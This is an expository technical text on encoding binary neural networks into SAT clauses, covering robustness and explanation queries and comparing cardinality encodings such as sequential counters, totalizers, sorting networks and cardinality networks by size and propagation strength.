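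Narodytska and colleagues also describe a universal version, in which a single perturbation must work on many images. The encoding uses one copy of the network per image and a variable qᵢ that is true when image i is misclassified. Another cardinality constraint requires at least a given share of the qᵢ to be true.

### Do two networks agree?

Engineers often shrink a trained network to fit a small device, and may want to know whether it still gives the same answers. Narodytska and colleagues write this as two networks with shared input variables:

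BNN₁(x) ∧ BNN₂(x) ∧ (o₁ ≠ o₂)

Here o₁ and o₂ are the classes that the networks predict. Each network has one variable per class, which is true when that class beats all others, and ten clauses forbid the same class from winning in both networks. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the networks agree on every valid input. This test is strict, because the networks fail it if they differ on even one image of pure noise.

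Two copies of the same network, given slightly different inputs, encode a question about global robustness: are there any two similar inputs that the network puts in different classes? A Hamming limit takes a slightly larger encoding here because neither input is fixed, so each pixel needs an auxiliary variable that is true when the two inputs differ there.

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) used a pseudo-Boolean solver to find, for each of 13 of Jia and Rinard's networks, two images that differ in a single pixel but are classified differently. Each search took under three minutes. Such a pair must exist whenever a network assigns two images to different classes, because the class has to change at some step as one image is changed into the other pixel by pixel. They conclude that efforts to establish even local robustness are misguided. That seems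 too strong, since a proof for a particular image remains valid for that image, though it doesn't carry over to images nobody checked.

### Which inputs settle the answer?

A solver can also help explain a decision. Pick a set S of pixels, fix them at their values in the image p, and let all other pixels vary freely. If the network still always answers c, the values in S are enough to determine the answer. The formula looks for an exception:

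BNN(x) ∧ (xⱼ = pⱼ for every j in S) ∧ wrong(c)

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the pixel set S is sufficient. A sufficient set is called a sufficient reason if removing any pixel from it would make it insufficient. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that "abductive explanation" and "prime implicant explanation" are names for the same concept.

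In the output layer with four inputs, the input (+1, −1, +1, +1) makes ¬x₂ and x₃ true and ¬x₄ false, so class 1 has exactly the two true literals it needs to win. The second and third inputs together are a sufficient reason for this result. With both fixed, the first and fourth can take any value, but freeing either the second or the third would allow class 2 to win.

For a whole network, Izza and Marques-Silva give a simple procedure that starts with every pixel fixed, then frees the pixels one at a time and runs the solver after each. If the solver finds an exception, the procedure fixes that pixel again. For an MNIST image, this takes 784 queries and produces a sufficient reason, though not necessarily the smallest one. Freeing the pixels in a different order can leave a different set fixed. Successive queries differ only in their one-literal clauses, so the network needs to be encoded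 only once. The basic procedure adds no cardinality constraints. A variant also requires the image to stay within a given distance of p, and if that is a Hamming distance, the variant needs the counting constraint again.

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, computed such explanations for BNNs by extending the encodings used for robustness. They also tried a weaker requirement, that the answer stay the same for a large enough share of the possible completions, because explanations can be too long for people to take in. This shortened the explanations for BNNs by one third to two thirds, but requires estimating how many completions keep the answer.

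*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) instead compiles the network into a decision diagram, a graph that tests one input after another. Finding a sufficient reason is easy once the diagram exists, so most of the difficulty is in compiling it.

An experiment with spiking networks suggests that the encoding of the neurons strongly affects how long these explanations take to compute. Neurons in such networks receive inputs over several time steps and fire when their running total reaches a threshold. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) explained the decisions of networks with only 8 to 32 hidden neurons, trained to tell three digits apart. The explanations contained, on average, between 98 and 214 of the 784 pixels. Their SAT encoding listed, for each neuron, every set of inputs large enough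 to make it fire, and one explanation took between 6 and 11 hours on average. With sums over integers and an SMT solver, it took between 3 and 8 minutes. They didn't try a SAT encoding with auxiliary variables for partial counts, so the experiment is weak evidence about SAT solvers in general, but it does show how slow it is to list the sets.

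## How does a sequential counter turn the count into clauses?

A sequential counter goes through a neuron's literals one at a time and keeps a running total, so the formula doesn't need to list the sets of inputs that activate the neuron. Sinz published this encoding in 2005 for cardinality constraints in general, and the first SAT encodings of BNNs used it almost unchanged.

The total is a unary count. For a neuron with literals l₁, …, lₙ and threshold k, let the variable r(i, j) mean "at least j of the first i literals are true". This can come about in two ways. Either the first i − 1 literals already include j true ones, or they include j − 1 and lᵢ is true as well:

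r(i, j) ↔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1))

At the edges the values are constants. "At least 0" is always true, and r(i, j) is false whenever j is larger than i.

### Four clauses per cell

We can picture the variables as a grid, with one column for each literal and one row for each value of the count. Each cell depends on two cells in the column before it, and four clauses state the whole equivalence:

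| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬r(i−1, j) ∨ r(i, j) | The count never falls. |
| ¬lᵢ ∨ ¬r(i−1, j−1) ∨ r(i, j) | A true literal raises the count. |
| ¬r(i, j) ∨ r(i−1, j) ∨ lᵢ | Only a true literal raises the count. |
| ¬r(i, j) ∨ r(i−1, j−1) | One literal raises the count by at most one. |

Translating the recurrence directly would add a third literal, r(i−1, j), to the last clause. That literal is unnecessary because r(i−1, j) can be true only if r(i−1, j−1) is.

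The first two clauses keep the count from being too low, and the other two keep it from being too high. Sinz's version has only the first two, which is enough for a constraint like "at most k" that must hold. A count that is too high does no harm there, because the solver can always choose the correct one. But a neuron's output can be true or false, and the next layer uses both values. With only the first two clauses, a solver could set every cell to true while all the literals are false. The neuron would then appear to be on when no input agrees with its weight, and the solver could report counterexamples that the real network doesn't produce.

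Outside neural networks, Konev and Lisitsa (2014) used the two-sided version in *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties* to keep running sums of −1s and +1s between an upper and a lower limit. They proved that for every such sequence of more than 1,160 terms, there are numbers d and k for which the terms at positions d, 2d, ..., kd add up to more than 2 or less than −2. They had already proved this with another encoding, but the counter made the computer-generated proof much smaller.

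The final cell, r(n, k), means "at least k of the n literals are true", which is exactly when the neuron outputs +1. Narodytska and colleagues connect it to the output variable v with the equivalence r(n, k) ↔ v. An encoder can avoid the two clauses of this equivalence by using v as the final cell.

### The grid for "at least 3 of 5"

Take the neuron with five inputs again:

v ↔ (x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ + x₄ + ¬x₅ ≥ 3)

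Its literals are l₁ = x₁, l₂ = x₂, l₃ = ¬x₃, l₄ = x₄ and l₅ = ¬x₅. The full grid has 5 × 3 = 15 cells, but six of them can never matter:

| | after l₁ | after l₂ | after l₃ | after l₄ | after l₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | r(1, 1) | r(2, 1) | r(3, 1) | not needed | not needed |
| at least 2 | false | r(2, 2) | r(3, 2) | r(4, 2) | not needed |
| at least 3 | false | false | r(3, 3) | r(4, 3) | r(5, 3) = v |

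The three cells at the bottom left are always false, since two literals can't include three true ones. The three at the top right can't affect the output because too few literals remain. After four literals, for example, a count of 1 can no longer reach 3, so it doesn't matter whether the count is 0 or 1.

In general, the row for "at least j" only needs the columns from j to n − k + j. That is n − k + 1 cells in each of k rows, or k(n − k + 1) in total, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 here. Written out, the nine cells are:

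- r(1, 1) ↔ l₁
- r(2, 1) ↔ r(1, 1) ∨ l₂
- r(3, 1) ↔ r(2, 1) ∨ l₃
- r(2, 2) ↔ l₂ ∧ r(1, 1)
- r(3, 2) ↔ r(2, 2) ∨ (l₃ ∧ r(2, 1))
- r(4, 2) ↔ r(3, 2) ∨ (l₄ ∧ r(3, 1))
- r(3, 3) ↔ l₃ ∧ r(2, 2)
- r(4, 3) ↔ r(3, 3) ∨ (l₄ ∧ r(3, 2))
- v ↔ r(4, 3) ∨ (l₅ ∧ r(4, 2))

Cells at the edge of the grid need fewer than four clauses because some of their neighbours are constants. The total is 4k(n − k + 1) − n − 1, which gives 30 clauses for this neuron, compared with 20 without auxiliary variables. For thresholds in the middle of the range, the counter first needs fewer clauses at seven inputs, with 56 instead of 70. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, it needs 10,099 clauses, while the encoding without auxiliary variables needs about 2 × 10²⁹.

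The published formulas for BNNs define all n × k cells. Unit propagation immediately fixes the cells that are always false, but the late ones stay in the formula even though they don't affect the result. Leaving them out matters most when k is large. For "at least 90 of 100", the full grid has 9,000 cells and the pruned one has 990. An encoder could get most of this saving by counting false literals instead. The neuron is off exactly when at least 11 literals are false, and a full grid for that count has 1,100 cells. After pruning, both ways of counting need the same number of cells.

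*A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver* (Wynn, 2018) shows that an encoding by Jabbour and colleagues, which looks quite unlike a counter, has the same clauses as Sinz's counter once its auxiliary variables are redefined and the rows and columns of the grid are swapped. The encoding assigns each true literal that the constraint requires to its own slot, like pigeons to pigeonholes.

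### How the output gets its value

Suppose the solver has set l₁, l₃ and l₄ to true and hasn't yet assigned l₂ or l₅. Three agreements are enough, so v must be true. Unit propagation gets there in these steps:

1. l₁ makes r(1, 1) true.
2. The count never falls, so r(2, 1) and r(3, 1) are true.
3. l₃ and r(2, 1) make r(3, 2) true, and r(4, 2) follows.
4. l₄ and r(3, 2) make r(4, 3) true.
5. r(4, 3) makes v true.

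The cells r(2, 2) and r(3, 3) stay open because they depend on l₂, but the output doesn't need them.

False literals work in a similar way. If l₃, l₄ and l₅ are false, then r(3, 3) is false, so r(4, 3) is false, and so v is false, whatever the values of l₁ and l₂.

Propagation also runs backwards, from the output to the inputs. If v is true and l₁ and l₂ are false, the other three literals must be true. Each literal raises the count by at most one, so r(4, 2) must be true because v is, and r(3, 1) must then be true as well. But r(2, 1) is false because l₁ and l₂ are false, so l₃ must be true to raise the count from 0 to 1. The same reasoning one column later gives l₄, and then l₅. The ten clauses without auxiliary variables allowed this inference in a single step, and unit propagation can still make it with the counter. Sinz states the general property for "at most k" that once k literals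 are true, unit propagation makes all the others false.

### The same grid as a decision diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a Boolean function as a graph. Each inner node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for true and one for false. To evaluate the function, we start at the root and follow the edges that match the input until we reach a leaf, which gives the function's value, 1 or 0. The variables come in the same order on every path, and we merge nodes that represent the same function.

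The counter's recurrence already describes such a graph. If lᵢ is true, r(i, j) equals r(i−1, j−1), and if lᵢ is false, it equals r(i−1, j). Each cell is therefore a node that tests lᵢ and leads to one of two cells in the previous column. In the example, the root is r(5, 3), which tests l₅. If l₅ is true, the first four literals must include two true ones, which is r(4, 2). Otherwise they must include three, which is r(4, 3). No path from the root reaches the three late cells, and the cells that are always false become the leaf 0. The nine cells of the pruned grid remain.

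*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2021) builds this diagram directly from a neuron's cardinality constraint, but tests the literals in the opposite order, starting with l₁. The nodes form a grid of k rows and n − k + 1 columns. A true literal leads one row down, and a false one leads one column to the right. A path that leaves the grid at the bottom has passed k true literals, so it ends in the leaf 1. A path that leaves on the right has passed n − k + 1 false literals, so the count can no longer reach k and the path ends in the leaf 0. The algorithm fills the grid from the bottom right corner so that both successors of a node exist before the node does. If a literal is a negated variable, the algorithm swaps the node's two edges.

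With l₁ true, l₂ false, and l₃ and l₄ true, the path goes down, right, down and down, and reaches the leaf 1 without testing l₅. Each node in this diagram describes how many of the remaining literals must still be true, while the counter records how many have been true so far. For example, the node after one true and one false literal means "at least 2 of the last 3". If we reverse the order of the literals, the nodes become exactly the counter's cells.

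Zhang and colleagues give the size of the diagram, and the time to build it, as O((n − k) · k). Eén and Sörensson (2006), in *Translating Pseudo-Boolean Constraints into SAT*, give the exact number of nodes as (n − k + 1) × k, which is also the size of the pruned counter. Their method turns each node into clauses as an "if-then-else", so the node takes the value of its "true" successor if the tested variable is true and of its "false" successor otherwise. This normally takes six clauses with three literals each, two of which are redundant but help unit propagation. In a diagram that counts, however, the "false" successor always implies the "true" successor, because the first requires at least j true literals among those remaining and the second requires only j − 1. Eén and Sörensson point out that two clauses with three literals and two with two literals are then enough, and these are the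 four clauses of the sequential counter.

*BDD4BNN* combines the diagrams of all neurons into one diagram per output class, limited to a chosen region of inputs, instead of translating them into clauses. It can then count exactly how many inputs in the region the network assigns to each class. It handled networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and was 5 to 1,340 times faster than a SAT-based method that only estimates the count. The diagrams are small because all weights have the same magnitude. Pseudo-Boolean constraints, whose weights can differ, can need diagrams with exponentially many nodes.

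### Counting in binary

Sinz's paper also contains a second design, the parallel counter, which is much smaller because it holds its counts in binary.

The design follows a hardware circuit by Muller and Preparata. It splits the literals into two halves, counts the true literals in each half by the same method, and adds the two counts digit by digit. The main component is a full adder, which adds three bits and outputs their sum as a two-digit binary number. The lower digit is called the sum bit and the higher digit the carry bit. If all three inputs are true, the sum is 3, or 11 in binary, so both outputs are true. A half adder does the same for two bits.

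For n literals, the circuit contains n − ⌊log n⌋ − 1 full adders and at most ⌊log n⌋ half adders, with logarithms to base 2. A one-sided encoding takes seven clauses per full adder and three per half adder, so the adders need at most 7n − 4⌊log n⌋ − 7 clauses. Comparing the total with k takes at most ⌊log n⌋ + 1 more. The constraint "at most k of n" therefore takes at most

7n − 3⌊log n⌋ − 6 clauses and 2n − 2 auxiliary variables,

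since each adder has two outputs. The threshold doesn't appear in either number. The table compares the one-sided encodings of "at most 49 of 100", including Donald Knuth's pruned version of the sequential counter, which Wynn uses:

| Encoding | Clauses | Auxiliary variables |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary variables | about 10²⁹ | 0 |
| Sequential counter, Sinz's version | 9,752 | 4,851 |
| Sequential counter, pruned by Knuth | 5,000 | 2,499 |
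| Parallel counter | at most 676 | at most 198 |

Encoding a neuron requires both directions here too. A full adder takes 14 clauses and a half adder takes 7 with the two-sided clauses that Eén and Sörensson list. The adders for 100 literals need at most 1,344 clauses, plus a few for the comparison with k, while the pruned sequential counter needs 10,099.

Twenty years later, the parallel counter is still the smallest known encoding of "at most k" when k is large relative to n, according to Krapivin and colleagues. They also found an error in Sinz's paper, which claims that every encoding needs at least n clauses for any k up to n − 2. The proof has a gap that can't be repaired, and the claim is false when k is very close to n.

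This compactness weakens unit propagation, as Eén and Sörensson show with the constraint "at least 4 of 6". One full adder adds l₁, l₂ and l₃, and another adds l₄, l₅ and l₆. A half adder adds their two sum bits, which produces a third carry. A last full adder adds the three carries, each of which is worth 2. Its carry is worth 4, so it is true exactly when at least four literals are true.

Suppose the constraint must hold and l₁ and l₄ are false. The other four literals must then all be true, but unit propagation derives none of them. It can't set any of the three carries, because the last adder only requires two of them to be true and doesn't determine which two. The first two adders each have one false input and two unknown ones, so their outputs stay unknown too.

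The solver therefore has to guess. If it guesses that l₂ is false, the first carry is false, so the second and third carries must be true. The second carry requires l₅ and l₆ to be true, which makes the second sum bit false, but the third carry requires that bit to be true. The solver can learn from this conflict that l₂ is true. With a sequential counter, it derives all four literals without guessing.

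If l₁ and l₄ are true instead, the count is at least 2. A sequential counter counts in unary and has a variable for this, r(6, 2), which it sets to true immediately. In binary, the count could be anything from 010 to 110. No digit is the same in all of these numbers, so none of the three gets a value. Eén and Sörensson suspect that binary also hurts learning, because a solver can only learn clauses about variables that exist, and binary needs several digits to express "at least 2".

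In Sinz's comparison, unit propagation is enough to check the constraint with the sequential counter, but the parallel counter requires search. Wynn left the parallel counter out of the experiments because earlier work had found it slow.

### Why early BNN work used the sequential counter

Narodytska and colleagues chose the sequential counter for their 2018 encoding. They rejected translating each neuron's integer inequalities directly into clauses because the formula would become too large, even with integers in binary. They didn't discuss the parallel counter, which grows only linearly and so isn't ruled out by that argument. In 2020, Narodytska and colleagues kept the sequential counter and remarked only that other encodings would work too.

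The sequential counter was probably chosen for practical reasons. Its recurrence fits on one line and is easy to check. Stating both directions adds clauses but no variables, and the last cell is already the neuron's output. Unit propagation also works well in both directions, which is not true of a binary counter.

The drawback is the size of the grid, which is largest when the threshold is near n/2. Even after pruning, a neuron with a threshold of 392 over all 784 pixels of a binary MNIST image needs 154,056 cells and about 615,000 clauses. Yang and colleagues attribute the large size of CNF encodings of BNNs mainly to the number of cardinality constraints. Jia and Rinard describe cardinality networks as "arguably more efficient", because they need on the order of n log² k clauses instead of nk. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* had already used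 cardinality networks for BNNs in 2019.

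## How do totalizers, sorting networks and cardinality networks count?

A sequential counter adds literals to a running total one at a time. The encodings in this section divide the literals into groups, count each group separately and then combine the counts. Like the sequential counter, they are based on circuits. Gocht, Martins and colleagues describe the general method, which is to design a circuit that checks the constraint and then write clauses for what the circuit computes. The encodings use different circuits, so they introduce variables for different partial results.

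### Totalizers

The totalizer, which Bailleux and Boufkhad introduced in 2003, is a binary tree whose leaves are the literals. Each inner node counts the true literals below it in unary, so a node with s leaves below it has s variables, meaning "at least 1" up to "at least s".

Each node gets its count by adding the counts of its two children. Say the left child has p leaves and the variables a(1), …, a(p), the right child has q leaves and the variables b(1), …, b(q), and the parent has r(1), …, r(p+q). Two kinds of clauses connect them, for every i from 0 to p and every j from 0 to q:

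| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬a(i) ∨ ¬b(j) ∨ r(i+j) | At least i on the left and at least j on the right make at least i + j. |
| a(i+1) ∨ b(j+1) ∨ ¬r(i+j+1) | At most i on the left and at most j on the right make at most i + j. |

"At least 0" is always true, and a(p+1) and b(q+1) are always false because a child can't have more true literals than it has literals. There are (p+1)(q+1) clauses of each kind, and one of each kind is trivially true, so a merge takes 2(p+1)(q+1) − 2 clauses.

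Take the neuron with five inputs and threshold 3 again, whose literals are l₁ = x₁, l₂ = x₂, l₃ = ¬x₃, l₄ = x₄ and l₅ = ¬x₅. One possible tree has a node a over l₁ and l₂, a node b over l₄ and l₅, a node c that adds l₃ to b, and a root that adds a and c:

- a(1) ↔ l₁ ∨ l₂
- a(2) ↔ l₁ ∧ l₂
- b(1) ↔ l₄ ∨ l₅
- b(2) ↔ l₄ ∧ l₅
- c(1) ↔ l₃ ∨ b(1)
- c(2) ↔ b(2) ∨ (l₃ ∧ b(1))
- c(3) ↔ l₃ ∧ b(2)
- v ↔ c(3) ∨ (a(1) ∧ c(2)) ∨ (a(2) ∧ c(1))

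A complete root would have five variables, but the neuron's output depends only on the one for "at least 3", so the encoding replaces that variable with v and omits the other four. This leaves 8 variables, including v, and 28 clauses. The pruned sequential counter for the same neuron has 9 variables and 30 clauses.

If l₁, l₃ and l₄ are true, then a(1), b(1) and c(1) are true. l₃ and b(1) together make c(2) true, and a(1) and c(2) make v true. Unit propagation also works down the tree. Suppose v is true and l₁ and l₂ are false. Then a(1) is false, so l₃, l₄ and l₅ must all be true. Unit propagation derives this in steps. The clause (a(1) ∨ c(3) ∨ ¬v) makes c(3) true, which forces l₃ and b(2), and b(2) forces l₄ and l₅.

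A totalizer's tree doesn't have to be balanced. The sequential counter is a totalizer whose tree is a chain, with every node adding one more literal. The two kinds of merge clauses then become exactly the counter's four clauses per cell. *A Parametric Approach for Smaller and Better Encodings of Cardinality Constraints* mentions earlier experiments that tuned how the literals are grouped and whether counts are unary or binary.

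The number of variables depends on how balanced the tree is. In a balanced tree, the nodes on each level together cover every literal once, so each level has n variables. There are log₂ n levels above the leaves, so the tree has n log₂ n variables.

The number of clauses grows faster than the number of variables, because a merge needs a clause for every pair of counts. Merging two counts of n/2 at the root takes about n²/2 clauses. The two merges on the level below take about n²/8 each, or n²/4 together, and each further level takes about half as many as the one above it. All levels together take about n² clauses, or exactly n² − n + 2n log₂ n if n is a power of two. A full totalizer for 256 literals has 2,048 variables and 69,376 clauses.

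### Cutting the counts off

A neuron with threshold k has the same output whether the count is k or more than k, so every node can stop counting at k. For "at most k", the nodes must count to k + 1 to detect a violation. Abío and colleagues credit this improvement to Büttner and Rintanen and give the encoding's size as O(nk) variables and O(nk²) clauses.

Those bounds are loose for a balanced tree. If we divide the literals into n/k groups of k, the tree inside each group is an ordinary totalizer with about k² clauses, so the groups together need about nk. The n/k − 1 merges above them each have k variables and k² + 2k clauses, which adds about another nk. The total is O(nk) clauses and, by the same count, O(n log k) variables. For "at least 16 of 1,024", cutting off the count at 16 reduces the clauses from about 1.07 million to about 42,000.

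Neurons benefit much less, because their thresholds tend to be near n/2. The root's two children have n/2 leaves each and can't count past that anyway, so only the root changes. But the root has half of the clauses, and a neuron needs only one of the root's outputs, which takes 2k + 1 clauses when k = n/2. For 256 literals and a threshold of 128, the totalizer shrinks to 1,793 variables and 36,353 clauses, compared with 16,512 variables and 65,791 clauses for the pruned sequential counter.

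### Changing k between calls

Some questions need a series of solver calls that differ only in a limit. To find the smallest number of binary pixels that must change before a BNN gives a different answer, for example, we can allow one changed pixel, then two, then three, until the solver finds a counterexample. Building a new formula each time would throw away everything the solver had learned.

The incremental totalizer avoids this by extending the tree. To raise the limit from 1 to 2, it adds a variable for the next value to every node that has more leaves than it currently counts, along with the merge clauses for the new sums. The old clauses remain true, so the clauses that the solver learned from them stay valid. The limit is an assumption, a literal that the solver treats as true for one call only. For "at most 1", the assumption is the negation of the root's "at least 2", and the next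 call replaces it with the negation of "at least 3".

Lowering a limit is even easier, since the tree already has the variable for the smaller count. This is common in MaxSAT, the problem of violating as few clauses as possible, because solvers often find one solution and then search for a better one. Tatabitovska (2023) describes the totalizer as a popular encoding in MaxSAT solvers. For a BNN, the incremental version helps with limits that are part of the query, such as the number of changed pixels, but not with neuron thresholds, which are fixed once training ends.

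### Counting with a remainder

The modulo totalizer reduces the number of clauses by splitting every large count into a quotient and a remainder. With a modulus of 10, it represents 37 as the quotient 3 and the remainder 7, both in unary. A count of up to 100 then needs 10 variables for the quotient and 9 for the remainder instead of 100.

Merging works like addition on paper. To add 37 and 25, the node first adds the remainders, 7 + 5 = 12, which gives a remainder of 2 and a carry. It then adds the quotients and the carry, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the result is 62. Both additions use short unary numbers, so the encoding has to list far fewer pairs.

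The best modulus m is near the square root of n. Groups of up to m literals can use an ordinary totalizer, which takes about m² clauses for each of the n/m groups. Each of the roughly n/m merges above them takes on the order of m² clauses for the remainders. The quotients at the root have up to n/m values, so merging them takes on the order of (n/m)² clauses, with fewer on each level below. With m = √n, the total is O(n√n) clauses, while the number of variables stays at O(n log n).

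The drawback is weaker unit propagation. Suppose the modulus is 10, a node adds two groups of six literals, and the solver has made four literals true in one group and three in the other. At least seven are true, so a neuron with threshold 7 must be on. But the five unassigned literals could still take the count to 10 or more, and the remainder would then start again from 0. The clauses therefore yield only "the remainder is at least 7, or there is a carry". Either one would switch the neuron on, but unit propagation can't do case analysis, so the output stays unassigned. If the solver then guesses that the output is false, it reaches a conflict immediately, so here the missed inference adds only one guess.

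### Sorting networks

Another way to count true literals is to sort them. If we put all the true ones first, the third position is true exactly when at least three literals are. A sorting network makes the same comparisons in the same order for every input, which makes it easier to write as clauses than most sorting programs, which choose what to compare next based on earlier comparisons. Eén and Sörensson used sorting networks in one of their three translations of pseudo-Boolean constraints.

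The only component is the comparator, which takes two values and outputs the larger one first. For Boolean values x₁ and x₂, the outputs are

y₁ = x₁ ∨ x₂ and y₂ = x₁ ∧ x₂

Each comparator adds two variables and six clauses:

| From inputs to outputs, if true | From inputs to outputs, if false |
|---|---|
| ¬x₁ ∨ y₁ | x₁ ∨ ¬y₂ |
| ¬x₂ ∨ y₁ | x₂ ∨ ¬y₂ |
| ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ y₂ | x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬y₁ |

The clauses on the left prevent too few outputs from being true, and those on the right prevent too many. As with the sequential counter, encoding a neuron requires both sets.

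The usual arrangement of comparators is odd-even merge sort, which Batcher published in 1968. It sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them. To merge two sorted lists, it merges their elements in odd positions, separately merges those in even positions, and finishes with one row of comparators. Four literals need five comparators:

1. (a₁, a₂) from l₁ and l₂
2. (b₁, b₂) from l₃ and l₄
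3. (d₁, d₂) from a₁ and b₁, the odd positions
4. (e₁, e₂) from a₂ and b₂, the even positions
5. (y₂, y₃) from d₂ and e₁

The sorted output is d₁, y₂, y₃, e₂. Suppose l₁ and l₂ are true and the other two are false. The first comparator gives (true, true) and the second gives (false, false). Comparing the odd positions gives d₁ = true and d₂ = false, and comparing the even positions gives e₁ = true and e₂ = false. The last comparator sorts d₂ and e₁ into y₂ = true and y₃ = false, so the output is true, true, false, false.

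One row of comparators is enough to finish the merge of two long lists. In a sorted list the true values come first, so the odd positions hold either as many of them as the even positions or one more. Across two lists, the odd positions therefore hold zero, one or two more true values than the even positions. The final row compares d₂ with e₁, d₃ with e₂ and so on. If the difference is one or two, all of these pairs are already in order. If it is zero, exactly one pair is out of order and its comparator swaps it, unless the values are all true or all false, in which case no swap is needed.

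The k-th output of a sorting network is true exactly when at least k of its input literals are true, so a neuron's output variable v can serve as that output. The other outputs give the result for other thresholds. In the quantized networks of Kovásznai and colleagues, each neuron has four constraints that share their literals and differ only in k, so four outputs of a single sorting network or totalizer could replace four separate encodings. Such sharing rarely helps in ordinary BNNs, because two neurons in a layer have the same input variables but usually negate different ones.

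The size follows from the recursion. Merging two lists of length m takes two merges of lists half as long plus m − 1 comparators in the last row, which comes to m log₂ m + 1. Sorting n literals means sorting two halves and merging them, so the totals are:

| Literals | Comparators | Variables | Clauses, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 8 | 19 | 38 | 114 |
| 256 | 3,839 | 7,678 | 23,034 |

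When n is a power of two, the network has exactly (n/4)(L² − L + 4) − 1 comparators, where L is log₂ n, so its size grows as O(n log² n). One logarithmic factor comes from the number of merging rounds and the other from the depth of each merge.

Small neurons don't benefit from sorting networks. Abío and colleagues generalized the recursion to lists of any length, so five literals don't have to be padded with three constants to reach eight. Their network sorts five literals with nine comparators, which take 18 variables and 54 clauses, nearly twice as many clauses as the totalizer needs for the same neuron. For thresholds of n/2, the totalizer has fewer clauses at 64 inputs (2,689 against 3,258) but more at 128 (9,729 against 8,826). It uses fewer variables at both sizes.

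### Cardinality networks

A full sorting network sorts more than a cardinality constraint requires. To check whether at least 10 of 1,000 literals are true, we don't need the other 990 in order. Asín, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues based an encoding on this observation in *Cardinality Networks and their Applications*.

Their cardinality network first rounds the number of outputs it needs up to a power of two, K, and divides the literals into blocks of K. Variables fixed to false fill the last block if it is short. An ordinary odd-even network sorts each block. The network then merges the blocks one after another, keeping only the first K outputs after each merge. This loses nothing, because a value that isn't among the first K of a partial list can't be among the first K of the whole list.

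Dropping outputs also removes comparators inside the merge. A full merge of two blocks of 16 takes 65 comparators, and the simplified one takes 48. Sorting the n/K blocks takes O(n log² K) comparators and merging them takes O(n log K), so the whole network has O(n log² k) variables and clauses, with k instead of the number of literals n inside the logarithm.

Asín and colleagues list the sizes of their networks for "at most k of 1,000". The table below compares their figures with the pruned sequential counter. All three encodings state only the direction that "at most" requires:

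| k | Sorting network, clauses | Cardinality network, clauses | Pruned sequential counter, clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 72,200 | 12,065 | 10,940 |
| 10 | about 72,200 | 18,825 | 20,780 |
| 15 | about 72,200 | 19,771 | 30,520 |
| 500 | about 72,200 | 59,879 | 500,000 |

For very small k, the plain sequential counter is the smallest of the three. Such values come up in BNN verification, for example when only five pixels may change. The cardinality network becomes smaller than the sequential counter somewhere between k = 5 and k = 10, and by k = 500 it is less than an eighth of the size.

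Only the bottom row resembles a neuron. In that row, the cardinality network is only about 17% smaller than the sorting network. Asín and colleagues report an advantage of more than a factor of two even at k = n/2, but they count three clauses per comparator for their own network and the standard six for the sorting network. A neuron needs all six in either network, so most of that advantage disappears.

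Thresholds above n/2 don't need larger networks, because an encoder can count the false literals instead, as with the sequential counter.

Abío and colleagues later improved the networks by combining two ways of merging lists. Merging short lists directly, with a clause for each pair of counts as in a totalizer, takes fewer variables than merging them with comparators, but the number of clauses grows faster with list length. Their program chooses between the two methods for each part of the network to minimize λ · (number of variables) + (number of clauses), where the user sets λ. If λ is 5, the program accepts up to five additional clauses to save one variable.

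The same mixture suits a neuron with a threshold of n/2. For 256 literals, two sorting networks can each sort 128, and the root of a totalizer can then compute the single output v with 257 clauses. The total is 5,885 variables and 17,909 clauses, fewer of each than with a sorting network or a cardinality network alone.

### From constraints to neurons

Asín and colleagues designed their cardinality networks for constraints that must hold. Say and Sanner (2018), in *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces*, adapted them to neurons, whose constraints may be true or false. They used BNNs for planning, where a BNN learns from data how an action changes the state of the world, for example how an enemy in a maze responds to the player's moves. The formula contains one copy of the BNN for each time step, and a solver looks for a sequence of actions that reaches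 the goal. With one of their maze BNNs and 12 time steps, the formula encodes 3,120 neurons, so the size of each neuron's encoding matters a good deal.

Their encoding builds a cardinality network with all six clauses per comparator and adds two clauses that make v equivalent to the k-th output:

(v ∨ ¬c(k)) ∧ (¬v ∨ c(k))

If the threshold k is more than half the fan-in n, the encoding negates the inputs and the output. The neuron is off exactly when at least n − k + 1 of its literals are false, so the network counts the false literals and connects the result to ¬v.

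Their previous encoding used sequential counters and treated the two implications separately: if v is true, the count reaches k, and if the count reaches k, v is true. Boudane, Jabbour and colleagues had shown in *Efficient Encodings of Conditional Cardinality Constraints* that unit propagation misses inferences in this kind of encoding. A single network that counts in both directions avoids this problem and needs only one set of counting variables.

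Say and Sanner's encoding can use larger blocks than a neuron needs. It sets the block size to the smallest power of two strictly greater than k. The constraint "exactly k" needs this, because output k + 1 has to be false, but a neuron only uses output k. For a neuron with 128 inputs and a threshold of 64, their rule gives blocks of 128, which is a complete sorting network with 1,471 comparators. Blocks of 64 would be enough and would need 1,342.

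*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* uses cardinality networks to estimate how many inputs satisfy a property. Auxiliary variables could make this estimate too high. The paper's example is the constraint x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, whose network is a single comparator with y₂ fixed to true. Only one input satisfies the constraint, but the constraint doesn't depend on y₁. If the encoding leaves y₁ free, the formula has two solutions for that input.

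Wynn found the same freedom in sequential counters, totalizers and sorting-based encodings. One solution to the main variables can have a very large number of auxiliary solutions, though extra clauses can reduce that number. *Quantitative Verification* instead counts only the distinct values of the input variables. It proves that this count is correct if the inputs that extend to a solution of the formula are exactly those that satisfy the constraint. The paper calls such encodings "equi-witnessable" and shows that joining them with "and" preserves the property, so it carries over from single constraints to a whole network.

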